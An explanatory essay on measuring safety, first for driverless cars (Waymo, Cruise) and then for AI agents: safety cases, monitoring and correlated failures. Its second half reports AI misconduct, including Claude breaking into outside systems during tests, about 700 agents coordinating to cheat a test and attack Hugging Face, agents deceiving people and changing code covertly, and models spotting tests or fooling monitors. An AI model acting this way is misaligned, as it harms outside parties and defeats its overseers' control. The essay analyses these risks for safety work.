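ISO 26262, a car industry safety standard, sorts harm into four classes: S0 is no injuries, S1 is light or moderate injuries, S2 is severe injuries that people will probably survive, and S3 is injuries that they may not survive. Waymo used these classes in a 2020 paper on 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, nearly all of it with a test driver aboard. The cars had 18 real collisions, most of them minor. Engineers also simulated what would have happened if the test drivers had not taken over, and found 29 more collisions. Without the simulations, the test drivers' skill would have made the software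 look safer than it was.

Before its cars run without a driver in a new area, Waymo tests the software on a large set of simulated scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers score each scenario for collisions and serious injury and compare the totals with acceptance criteria for that area. Waymo also compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

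In general, engineers can estimate the rate of crashes in severity class k as

λ_k = Σ e_i × c_i × s_ik

Here e_i is how often situation i comes up per million miles, c_i is the chance that it ends in a collision, and s_ik is the chance that such a collision falls into class k. Road mileage provides e_i, simulation provides c_i, and past crashes show how badly people are hurt at different impact speeds. The figures below are invented.

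| Situation | Times per million miles | Chance of a collision | Chance that a collision causes serious injury | Collisions per million miles | Serious crashes per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver behind brakes late | 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Another car runs a red light | 5 | 1% | 4% | 0.05 | 2 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 2 | 1% | 20% | 0.02 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | | 0.57 | 6.5 |

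Late braking by the driver behind leads to 88% of the collisions but only 8% of the serious crashes. Suppose a software update halves those collisions but doubles the chance of hitting a pedestrian. Total collisions then fall by 40%, while serious crashes rise by 58%. If the only limit were on total collisions, engineers would approve the update, but a separate limit on serious crashes could stop it. The method also depends on a complete list of situations, because the estimated risk excludes any that the engineers leave out.

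### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the table are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The 95% ranges come from an exact Poisson calculation on Waymo's counts and do not include uncertainty in the human figures.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
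|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The first two classes have plenty of events. The third has enough to conclude that Waymo's cars are in far fewer serious crashes, but a few more cases would change the exact percentage. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Adding two missed cases would raise the count from three to five and lower the reduction to 91%.

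Evidence from a single city can be even weaker. Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had no serious crashes 30% of the time.

The human figures are also uncertain. About a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its own cars look slightly worse than they are. It adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that the validity of such comparisons depends on how researchers construct the benchmark and on the operating conditions.

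The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, which left 64. Waymo's rate for these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate for injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure of 82%. The results for police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

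IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the federal regulator. This can show that a company has an unusual share of rear-end crashes, but not whether its cars crash more often than human drivers do.

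### What the mileage shows about deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves on deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths needs

3 / (1.09 × 10^-8) = about 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% takes far longer. The relative error of a count of n deaths is about 1.96/√n, so n has to be about 96, which means 8.8 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years for the first target and 400 for the second. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into use.

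Waymo had driven nearly 275 million miles by June 2026 and, at more than 4 million miles a week, must have passed that target soon afterwards. But the target applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Humanoid Liability calls this the first fatal crash involving a truly driverless vehicle. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

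In both cases another car hit first. But Waymo's comparison and the national death rate both include crashes regardless of fault. A fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles to reach the same 95% confidence, and a fleet with two needs about 580 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads.

Waymo acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles to detect a difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. So nobody has shown from the crash record that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The large fall in serious crashes, which include fatal ones, makes a lower death rate plausible, but three events are too few to show whether deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries.

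Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat the human mistakes that led to those deaths, but much weaker evidence about whether it makes mistakes that people would not.

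### Whether minor crashes predict serious ones

Because severe crashes are so rare, it would be useful to estimate their rate from minor ones, but this works only if both have the same causes in similar proportions. The method goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and claimed in 1931 that for every serious workplace injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a pyramid. If the ratio is fixed, 600 harmless accidents imply two serious injuries, and halving the harmless accidents should halve the serious injuries.

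Among human drivers, about 1 injury crash in 18 is serious (58 out of 1,024). That ratio predicts about 10 serious crashes among Waymo's 183 injury crashes, but there were only 3, so the prediction was too pessimistic by a factor of about three. If the human ratio held for Waymo, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing so few.

The likely reason is that Waymo's cars have different kinds of crashes from human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of their injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers. Intersection crashes, which are often more violent, make up 8%, compared with 39%. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. An analyst can learn very little from these minor collisions about how the car would respond to someone lying in the road.

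Other people's mistakes also complicate the inference. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes a 2023 case in which the fleeing driver hit a Waymo and another car, then two pedestrians on the sidewalk, one of whom suffered major injuries. Waymo's own statistics count such a crash against it, but the crash is weak evidence about how often Waymo's software would make a dangerous choice.

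The pyramid can also make a system look too safe. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions at its refineries. The explosion began when workers overfilled a distillation tower, an error that preventing slips and falls does not address.

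Minor events are more useful for estimating the risk of severe crashes when they could be the first stage of one. Engineers should worry more about deaths when a car brakes late and misses a pedestrian by a foot than when it scrapes a curb while parking.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

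Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact is usually sensible because it gets the car out of traffic, but here it made the injury worse. In a conventional machine, a more severe outcome usually requires another safeguard to fail, but the Cruise car did further harm by carrying out its safeguard in the wrong situation.

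A count of Cruise's minor crashes would not have revealed this danger, because it appeared only when someone was trapped under the car. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that without a repair, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then, its cars had travelled about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was 5% to 39%.

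How researchers count crashes also affects whether this kind of harm appears in the statistics. Waymo rates a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole crash sequence, so its method would count the Cruise crash as serious even though a human driver started it. A study limited to crashes that driverless cars started could leave out the Cruise crash.

### Safer than the average driver

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that being safer than a human driver on average is not enough to make a driverless car acceptable. One of his reasons is that the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car could beat that average and still be more dangerous than a careful driver.

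A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars, though not with better drivers. Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of all human drivers and 90% below those of people driving 2018 to 2021 models. Waymo says it can't compare its crash record with that of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Koopman also objects that risk can shift from one group to another without showing up in the average. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 15 occupants and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 75%, and pedestrians never chose to ride in the cars. Waymo's record shows no sign of such a shift so far, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

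Koopman's objection about negligence is harder to answer with statistics. Courts don't accept an otherwise excellent record as an excuse for running a red light, and he thinks a company should not be able to excuse its software that way either. For example, Waymo's school bus violations could have continued without spoiling its average safety record, but the company knew of a specific danger to children and could fix it. British regulators apply a similar principle when they require further reductions in a risk already below the limit.

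The usual reply is that waiting for much safer cars leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a later RAND study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving with a death rate 10% lower, about 400 more people would die for each year they were delayed.

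This reply assumes someone knows the cars are safer. If their death rate were 10% higher, the same deployment would cause 400 more deaths a year. The argument for early deployment is therefore much stronger for Waymo, with 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles, than for a company that has only simulations.

The two positions are compatible if the average is a minimum requirement and not the whole test. *Risk Management Core* (2023) allows several acceptance criteria for one vehicle, so a regulator could require a lower overall injury rate, no increase in risk for pedestrians, and prompt repair of known defects. Waymo does not treat its crash comparison as proof that its cars are "safe enough" and relies on its safety case for that claim. Cruise's record supports this caution, because the company had reported 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million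 driverless miles, but its software still could not detect when a person was under the car.

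## AI agents: safety cases for systems that choose their own actions

An AI agent can open any file, run any command and contact any computer that its permissions allow. Developers began only in late 2025 to publish safety arguments about harm that agents initiate on their own. These arguments consist mostly of procedures and judgements, and contain little resembling the failure rates that aircraft engineers use.

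### What OpenAI wants before a training run

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning. In this training, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI wants a safety case before a run starts and before it continues.

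As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, the safety case has to cover three technical safeguards. Staff and AI agents look for training tasks that would reward cheating, and track whether the model has learned to recognise tests and adjust its behaviour. Engineers contain the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with several layers of protection, and keep attacking the sandbox to find weak points. Monitoring software checks for known kinds of misbehaviour, and training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline.

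Another team member then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run it affects. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find what in the training caused it, and OpenAI publishes the findings.

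A written dissent could have helped on the 737 MAX, where one set of assumptions about pilots determined the severity class and every later decision based on it. But written dissent works only if people feel free to disagree. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings and how OpenAI communicated them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

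None of these requirements limits how often harm may occur. As with DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, a run could meet them all whether its failure rate was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

In its account of 18 November, OpenAI says it contains models in sandboxes during research, tests and closely monitors them when staff use them, and adds further protection when it releases them. It paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training now runs offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Outsiders could at least check that figure, but it is a response time, not a probability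 of harm.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's documents are closer to a conventional safety case, with a top claim and supporting sub-claims. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes the risk that a model's own actions would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

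Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the newest full assessment. It considers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation will use it to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including doing safety research badly on purpose, planting hidden flaws in code, escaping to outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments. Its main claim is that the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour is low.

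| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| Capability | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Misbehaviour already seen | Expected harm is low |
| Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that affects most situations | Very unlikely to exist |
| Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that appears only in some situations | Expected harm is low |
| Oversight of known or situation-dependent misalignment | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
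| Oversight of unnoticed misalignment that affects most situations | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Completeness | The list of threats is sufficient |
| Misalignment that someone has built in deliberately | Low risk |

"Covert capabilities" means the ability to undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on without leaving evidence. Most of the argument depends on this first claim, because Anthropic repeatedly reasons that it would have seen signs of any severe misalignment. Suppose it is 95% sure of the claim. In the remaining 5% of cases, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, and the chance of severe misalignment might be, say, 1 in 10. That alone adds 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200, to the chance that a severely misaligned model is in use, however strong the later claims are. The arithmetic is the same as for a flawed argument about a collider.

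The oversight claims have a similar weak point. For harm that people can reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to try many times, that many of these attempts would be visible to monitors, and that monitors would catch at least one in time for staff to act. If monitors independently catch 30% of attempts, the chance that they miss all of ten attempts is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If there is also a 1 in 10 chance that the model has found a blind spot that hides all its attempts, the figure rises to about 12%. When a single success does irreversible damage, the model doesn't need repeated attempts, and the same monitors would miss a single attempt 70% of the time. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably prevent catastrophe in those cases too.

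Anthropic says the assessment could be wrong if models have stronger covert abilities than it believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or change suddenly in ability or inclination as they grow. The report also goes out of date quickly because it covers events only up to 15 July 2026, as the blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. By then, Anthropic's strongest model was one it calls Model 2, which it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

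### Ratings in words, and one real count

In June, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 as "very low". The executive summary at first said "low", and Anthropic corrected it later that month. In its September system card, Anthropic explained that the rating was now "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for the newest model, but calls such assessments "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement that the data do not determine, though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

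Outside reviewers have worked with limited information. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found several sub-claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. If that period was four weeks, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that major incidents happen less often than about once every nine days.

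METR later reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relying solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Such a review can reveal gaps in the reasoning, but it can't establish whether the monitors work as described.

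Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no others as severe.

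| Transcripts | Incidents | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 in which Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million in which the wider search found signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All 481 million in the wider search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they describe nearly the same events. The bottom row is the least useful, despite being the most reassuring, because Claude had no opportunity to break into anything in most of those transcripts. The top row is a better guide for an agent doing security work on a live network, though three incidents from one faulty set-up are a poor basis for any rate.

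The count also depends on how well the search worked. It found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The count also excludes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. The fourth incident dates from January 2026, but nobody found it until August. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and METR took that model's clean public record into account in its March review.

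### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in tests

A model that handles a billion tasks will show failures that its developer never saw in testing. If it fails once in every 10 million tasks on average, it will average 100 failures in a billion tasks, but a test of 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of showing none. If one failure in a hundred is serious, the developer should expect one serious failure in the billion.

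Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate such rates from much smaller samples. They rely on the fact that some prompts are far more likely than others to produce bad behaviour:

1. Collect a few hundred or a few thousand prompts like those the model will receive in use.
2. For each prompt, estimate the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular phrase even if the model never produces it in the test.
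3. Rank the prompts by this chance and fit a curve to the top of the ranking.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected in use.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. Near the top of the ranking, the share of prompts whose chance of bad behaviour is above τ (tau) is roughly

S(τ) = c × [ln(1/τ)]^k

where c and k are constants that researchers estimate from the sample. In the invented example below, k is about 3.3, which makes prompts ten times rarer each time τ rises to its own square root.

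| Chance of bad behaviour is above | Share of prompts | Expected in 1,000 test prompts | Expected in a million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| About 1 in 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

Testers who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would see no bad behaviour about 94% of the time. A million prompts would produce the bad behaviour about 57 times. This can be forecast because the first three rows contain enough prompts to estimate the curve, and the curve gives the last two.

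Jones and colleagues tested the method on harmful information about 19 substances. For each substance, they drew 1,000 random test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast what share of prompts would be above thresholds from 10% to 90%. The forecasts worked well in all settings, even for behaviour that did not appear in the test set. A rival method, which assumed a lognormal curve, moderately underestimated the highest chances and therefore greatly underestimated how often the behaviour would occur. Two curves can thus fit the same test results but give very different estimates for rare cases, as they do for wars and earthquakes.

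A 2026 successor, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, combines a more efficient way of estimating the risk of each prompt with a similar forecast. If a share s of prompts has a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n prompts in use is above it is

1 - (1 - s)^n

In the example, 1 prompt in 10,000 has a risk above 10%. The chance of meeting at least one such prompt is 63% over 10,000 prompts and more than 99% over 50,000.

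These forecasts are the closest AI developers have to an engineer's failure rate. They require someone to specify the bad behaviour in advance, and the formula assumes that prompts in deployment are independent and come from the same population as the test prompts. That assumption is reasonable when strangers ask a chatbot unrelated questions, but it fits agents less well, because each step an agent takes depends on its earlier steps and its instructions may come from another agent.

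### When one trigger moves every agent

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. On average, one misbehaves each day. If they are independent, the chance that all of them misbehave on the same day is

(1/1,000)^1,000 = 10^-3000

Now suppose one shared trigger, such as a phrase in a document they all read, makes every agent misbehave, and the trigger turns up on 1 day in 1,000. Each agent's chance of misbehaving is unchanged, and so is the average.

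| Outcome on a given day | Independent agents | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No agent misbehaves | 37% | 99.9% |
| At least 10 misbehave | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 1,000 misbehave | 10^-3000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared trigger, an event with 1,000 misbehaving agents is as frequent as an event with one. On an F-N curve that plots misbehaving agents instead of deaths, the line is flat over this range, so its slope a is 0. The company would also see fewer bad days than if the agents were independent, and might conclude that its agents were safer.

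Even a small shared cause can make many agents misbehave at once. Suppose each of 1,000 agents misbehaves on 1 day in 1,000, and 1% of that chance comes from a trigger they all share. All 1,000 will then misbehave together on about 1 day in 100,000. Tests of one agent at a time could not distinguish this from complete independence, because they measure only each agent's own rate of 1 in 1,000.

Redundant aircraft computers can have the same problem, but engineers can give them different hardware and separate power supplies. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they all share whatever the model learned in training. Using different models would help but has some drawbacks, and models with similar training may still share weaknesses.

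### Recognised tests and high stakes

Unlike a valve, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. If it detects a share s of its tests and behaves well whenever it does, testers will measure only (1 - s) times its true rate of misbehaviour. Running more tests does not correct this. A million tests without a failure normally show that the rate is below 3 in a million. If the model detected 99% of them, only 10,000 were informative, and the bound is 3 in 10,000.

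The error probably grows with severity, because a test that offers a model the chance to sabotage a power grid looks more staged than a request to tidy some files. The figures here are invented, and each class is ten times as harmful as the one above it.

| Class of misbehaviour | True rate | Share of tests recognised | Rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Serious | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
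| Severe | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1 in 10 million |

All three classes actually contribute equally to the expected harm, but in the tests severe misbehaviour seems to contribute only a fiftieth as much as mild misbehaviour. An agent's ability to recognise tests can therefore make worse outcomes look rare enough to be acceptable when they are not.

Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic counted, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but the systems it entered were real. A model that is willing to attack simulated targets can do real harm when a simulation turns out to be connected to real systems, even if it would never attack a target it knew to be real.

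An agent may also be most likely to misbehave when the stakes are highest, because misbehaving would then achieve the most. Suppose an agent misbehaves at random in 1 of every 10 million tasks, and 1 task in a million offers an opportunity for severe harm. A billion tasks then include 1,000 such opportunities, and the expected number of severe events is 0.0001. If the agent instead misbehaves in 1% of those 1,000 tasks, the expected number is 10. Its overall rate of misbehaviour rises only from 100 to 110 per billion tasks, so a developer tracking that rate would hardly notice the change.

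Most of the evidence that models behave this way comes from simulations. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described agents that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts in invented high-stakes scenarios. In a June progress report, METR (2026) put little weight on such demonstrations. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. That is reassuring about agents' goals, but less so about the severity of the harm they could cause, because an agent that overreaches to finish a task can do more damage as its abilities and permissions grow.

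The risk from a model can rise even as its failure rate falls. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the final version of Claude Mythos attempted destructive actions in only 0.3% of cases in tests that looked for them, and it was less destructive than Opus 4.6. The same analysis suggests that the remaining failures may become much more severe as people give more capable models more independence.

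### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each agent was supposed to work alone, so the incident is the best real evidence on whether agents fail independently. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, jointly investigated it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept it. The investigators found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

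If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, about one would have joined. At anything near that rate, it would be practically impossible for 700 to join by chance. An analyst who had watched the same 1,200 agents behave well the week before might have concluded, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1 in 400 would misbehave. But agents that can influence one another are closer to a single trial than to 1,200 separate ones, so their good behavior that week would have been very weak evidence of safety.

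The agents had similar training and faced a similar task, and the message board let one agent's discovery reach the rest. A standard epidemic model shows how much the message board can matter. If each agent that joins draws in half an agent on average, one starter leads to about two participants in total. If each draws in 1.5, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58% of the population, the same share as 700 out of 1,200. The match does not prove that the attack spread this way, but in such a model, a modest change in how easily agents persuade one another can turn an incident with two agents into one with hundreds.

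About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, and at least one refused to take part after judging the activity malicious. The dependence between agents was therefore partial. The shared trigger in the 1,000-agent example is an extreme case, but the independent version is much further from what happened.

For the investigation, Greenblatt and two METR employees worked at OpenAI's offices for only six days in total and focused mostly on a single week, according to beSpacific's repost of the investigators' report (2026). The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI made none that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI concludes from its own investigations that the whole industry needs stronger security standards.

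Component failure rates also do not capture one reason the outcome was severe. The agents were only trying to do well on a test, but they harmed an outside company because they could reach it. After the first barriers failed, the agents did the rest deliberately and skillfully, so the harm could grow without more unlucky failures.

### Layers, monitors and off switches

Developers reply that no single safeguard has to be perfect. OpenAI combines alignment training, sandboxes, blocking and monitoring so that each layer can catch what another misses. If three layers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, 1 attempt in 1,000 gets through. But if a single cause disables all three 1 time in 50, about 1 attempt in 48 gets through, and a fourth layer with the same weakness hardly changes that.

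The company itself may be a common cause of failure in several safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about inadequate security months before the break-in. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the company could release its models on time. Such pressure can weaken sandboxes, monitoring and review at once. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

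Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. METR found in June that the most advanced models still needed such reasoning for hard tasks, so reading it was likely to work. Real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and models could disable or fool some of them. The advantage may not last. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been investigating why monitors had become less able to follow the reasoning of Astra-class models. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million suspicious transcripts in its search. This makes such a search practical, but Claude may overlook the same things as a reviewer that it overlooked as an agent.

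Halting systems limit how long an incident lasts, even when nobody foresaw its cause. In November OpenAI introduced one called Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. A halt may take 35 seconds, in which time 1,200 agents that each act once every five seconds would take 8,400 actions. That could be too many if one action does irreversible damage. But the July agents coordinated for days, and in an incident like theirs, the time it takes someone to notice matters far more than the time it takes to stop the agents. Better monitoring helps people notice sooner, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to its computing costs.

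The most direct evidence for the argument that worse outcomes are rarer comes from a test that OpenAI described in July. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved, but with new monitoring. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. If that pattern holds generally, monitors are most likely to stop the worst actions, and the frequency of outcomes should fall steeply as their severity rises.

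The test covered few cases, all of a kind OpenAI already knew about. In one of the misses, a model explored other machines without good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. The attempt failed, and OpenAI counted the episode as low-severity. An aircraft engineer would classify it by what could have happened if the attempt had succeeded.

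## The dispute between safety engineers and AI safety researchers

Safety engineers and AI developers disagree about how to grade a failed break-in, and some of the engineers also think AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without the methods behind it. Some AI researchers reply that nobody can make those methods work for advanced AI in time. Critics of the severity-rarity argument can dispute its estimates of how bad and how rare the outcomes are, its acceptance criterion, or the institution that judges the case. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people criticizing different parts.

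### Tests at release, or control throughout a system's life

Feakins and colleagues, of the University of York, object mainly to how AI developers estimate rarity. In their view, an AI safety case usually concludes that a model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. In established practice, engineers argue that a system is safe because they identified its hazards early and controlled them from the first design until the system goes out of service. Aircraft are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

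One of the main papers Feakins and colleagues criticize is *Safety Cases* (2024), an influential early paper by Joshua Clymer and three others. Under its method, a developer divides an AI system into subsystems, such as an agent and the program that monitors it. The developer argues that each subsystem has an "acceptably low probability" of causing an unacceptable outcome alone, and then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one. Feakins and colleagues point out that the method concentrates on the decision to deploy and gives little attention to earlier choices, such as whether to filter weapons information out of the training data or whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read.

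Those earlier choices can matter more than the tests. Suppose a model either is safe or has a flaw that makes it fail once in 1,000 tasks, and it passes 1,000 tests. If it had a 50% chance of being safe before the tests, the chance that it has the flaw is now 27%. If careful development had already raised the chance of safety to 90%, the chance of a flaw is now 4%. Without the careful development, the model would have to pass about 3,200 tests to bring the chance of a flaw down to 4%.

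But somebody has to justify the 90%, and Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem about aircraft software. Aircraft makers can at least point to decades of service by aircraft developed this way. AI developers have no such record, so the York approach gives them a better place to look for evidence but no way to judge how strong that evidence is.

Feakins and colleagues also question a common reason AI researchers give for borrowing safety cases, which is their long use in aviation and nuclear power. If the AI version leaves out the methods used in those industries, their experience is no reason to trust it. This seems right, but it is more an objection to calling such a document a safety case than to the tests it contains. Feakins and colleagues think those tests could form an important part of a proper safety case.

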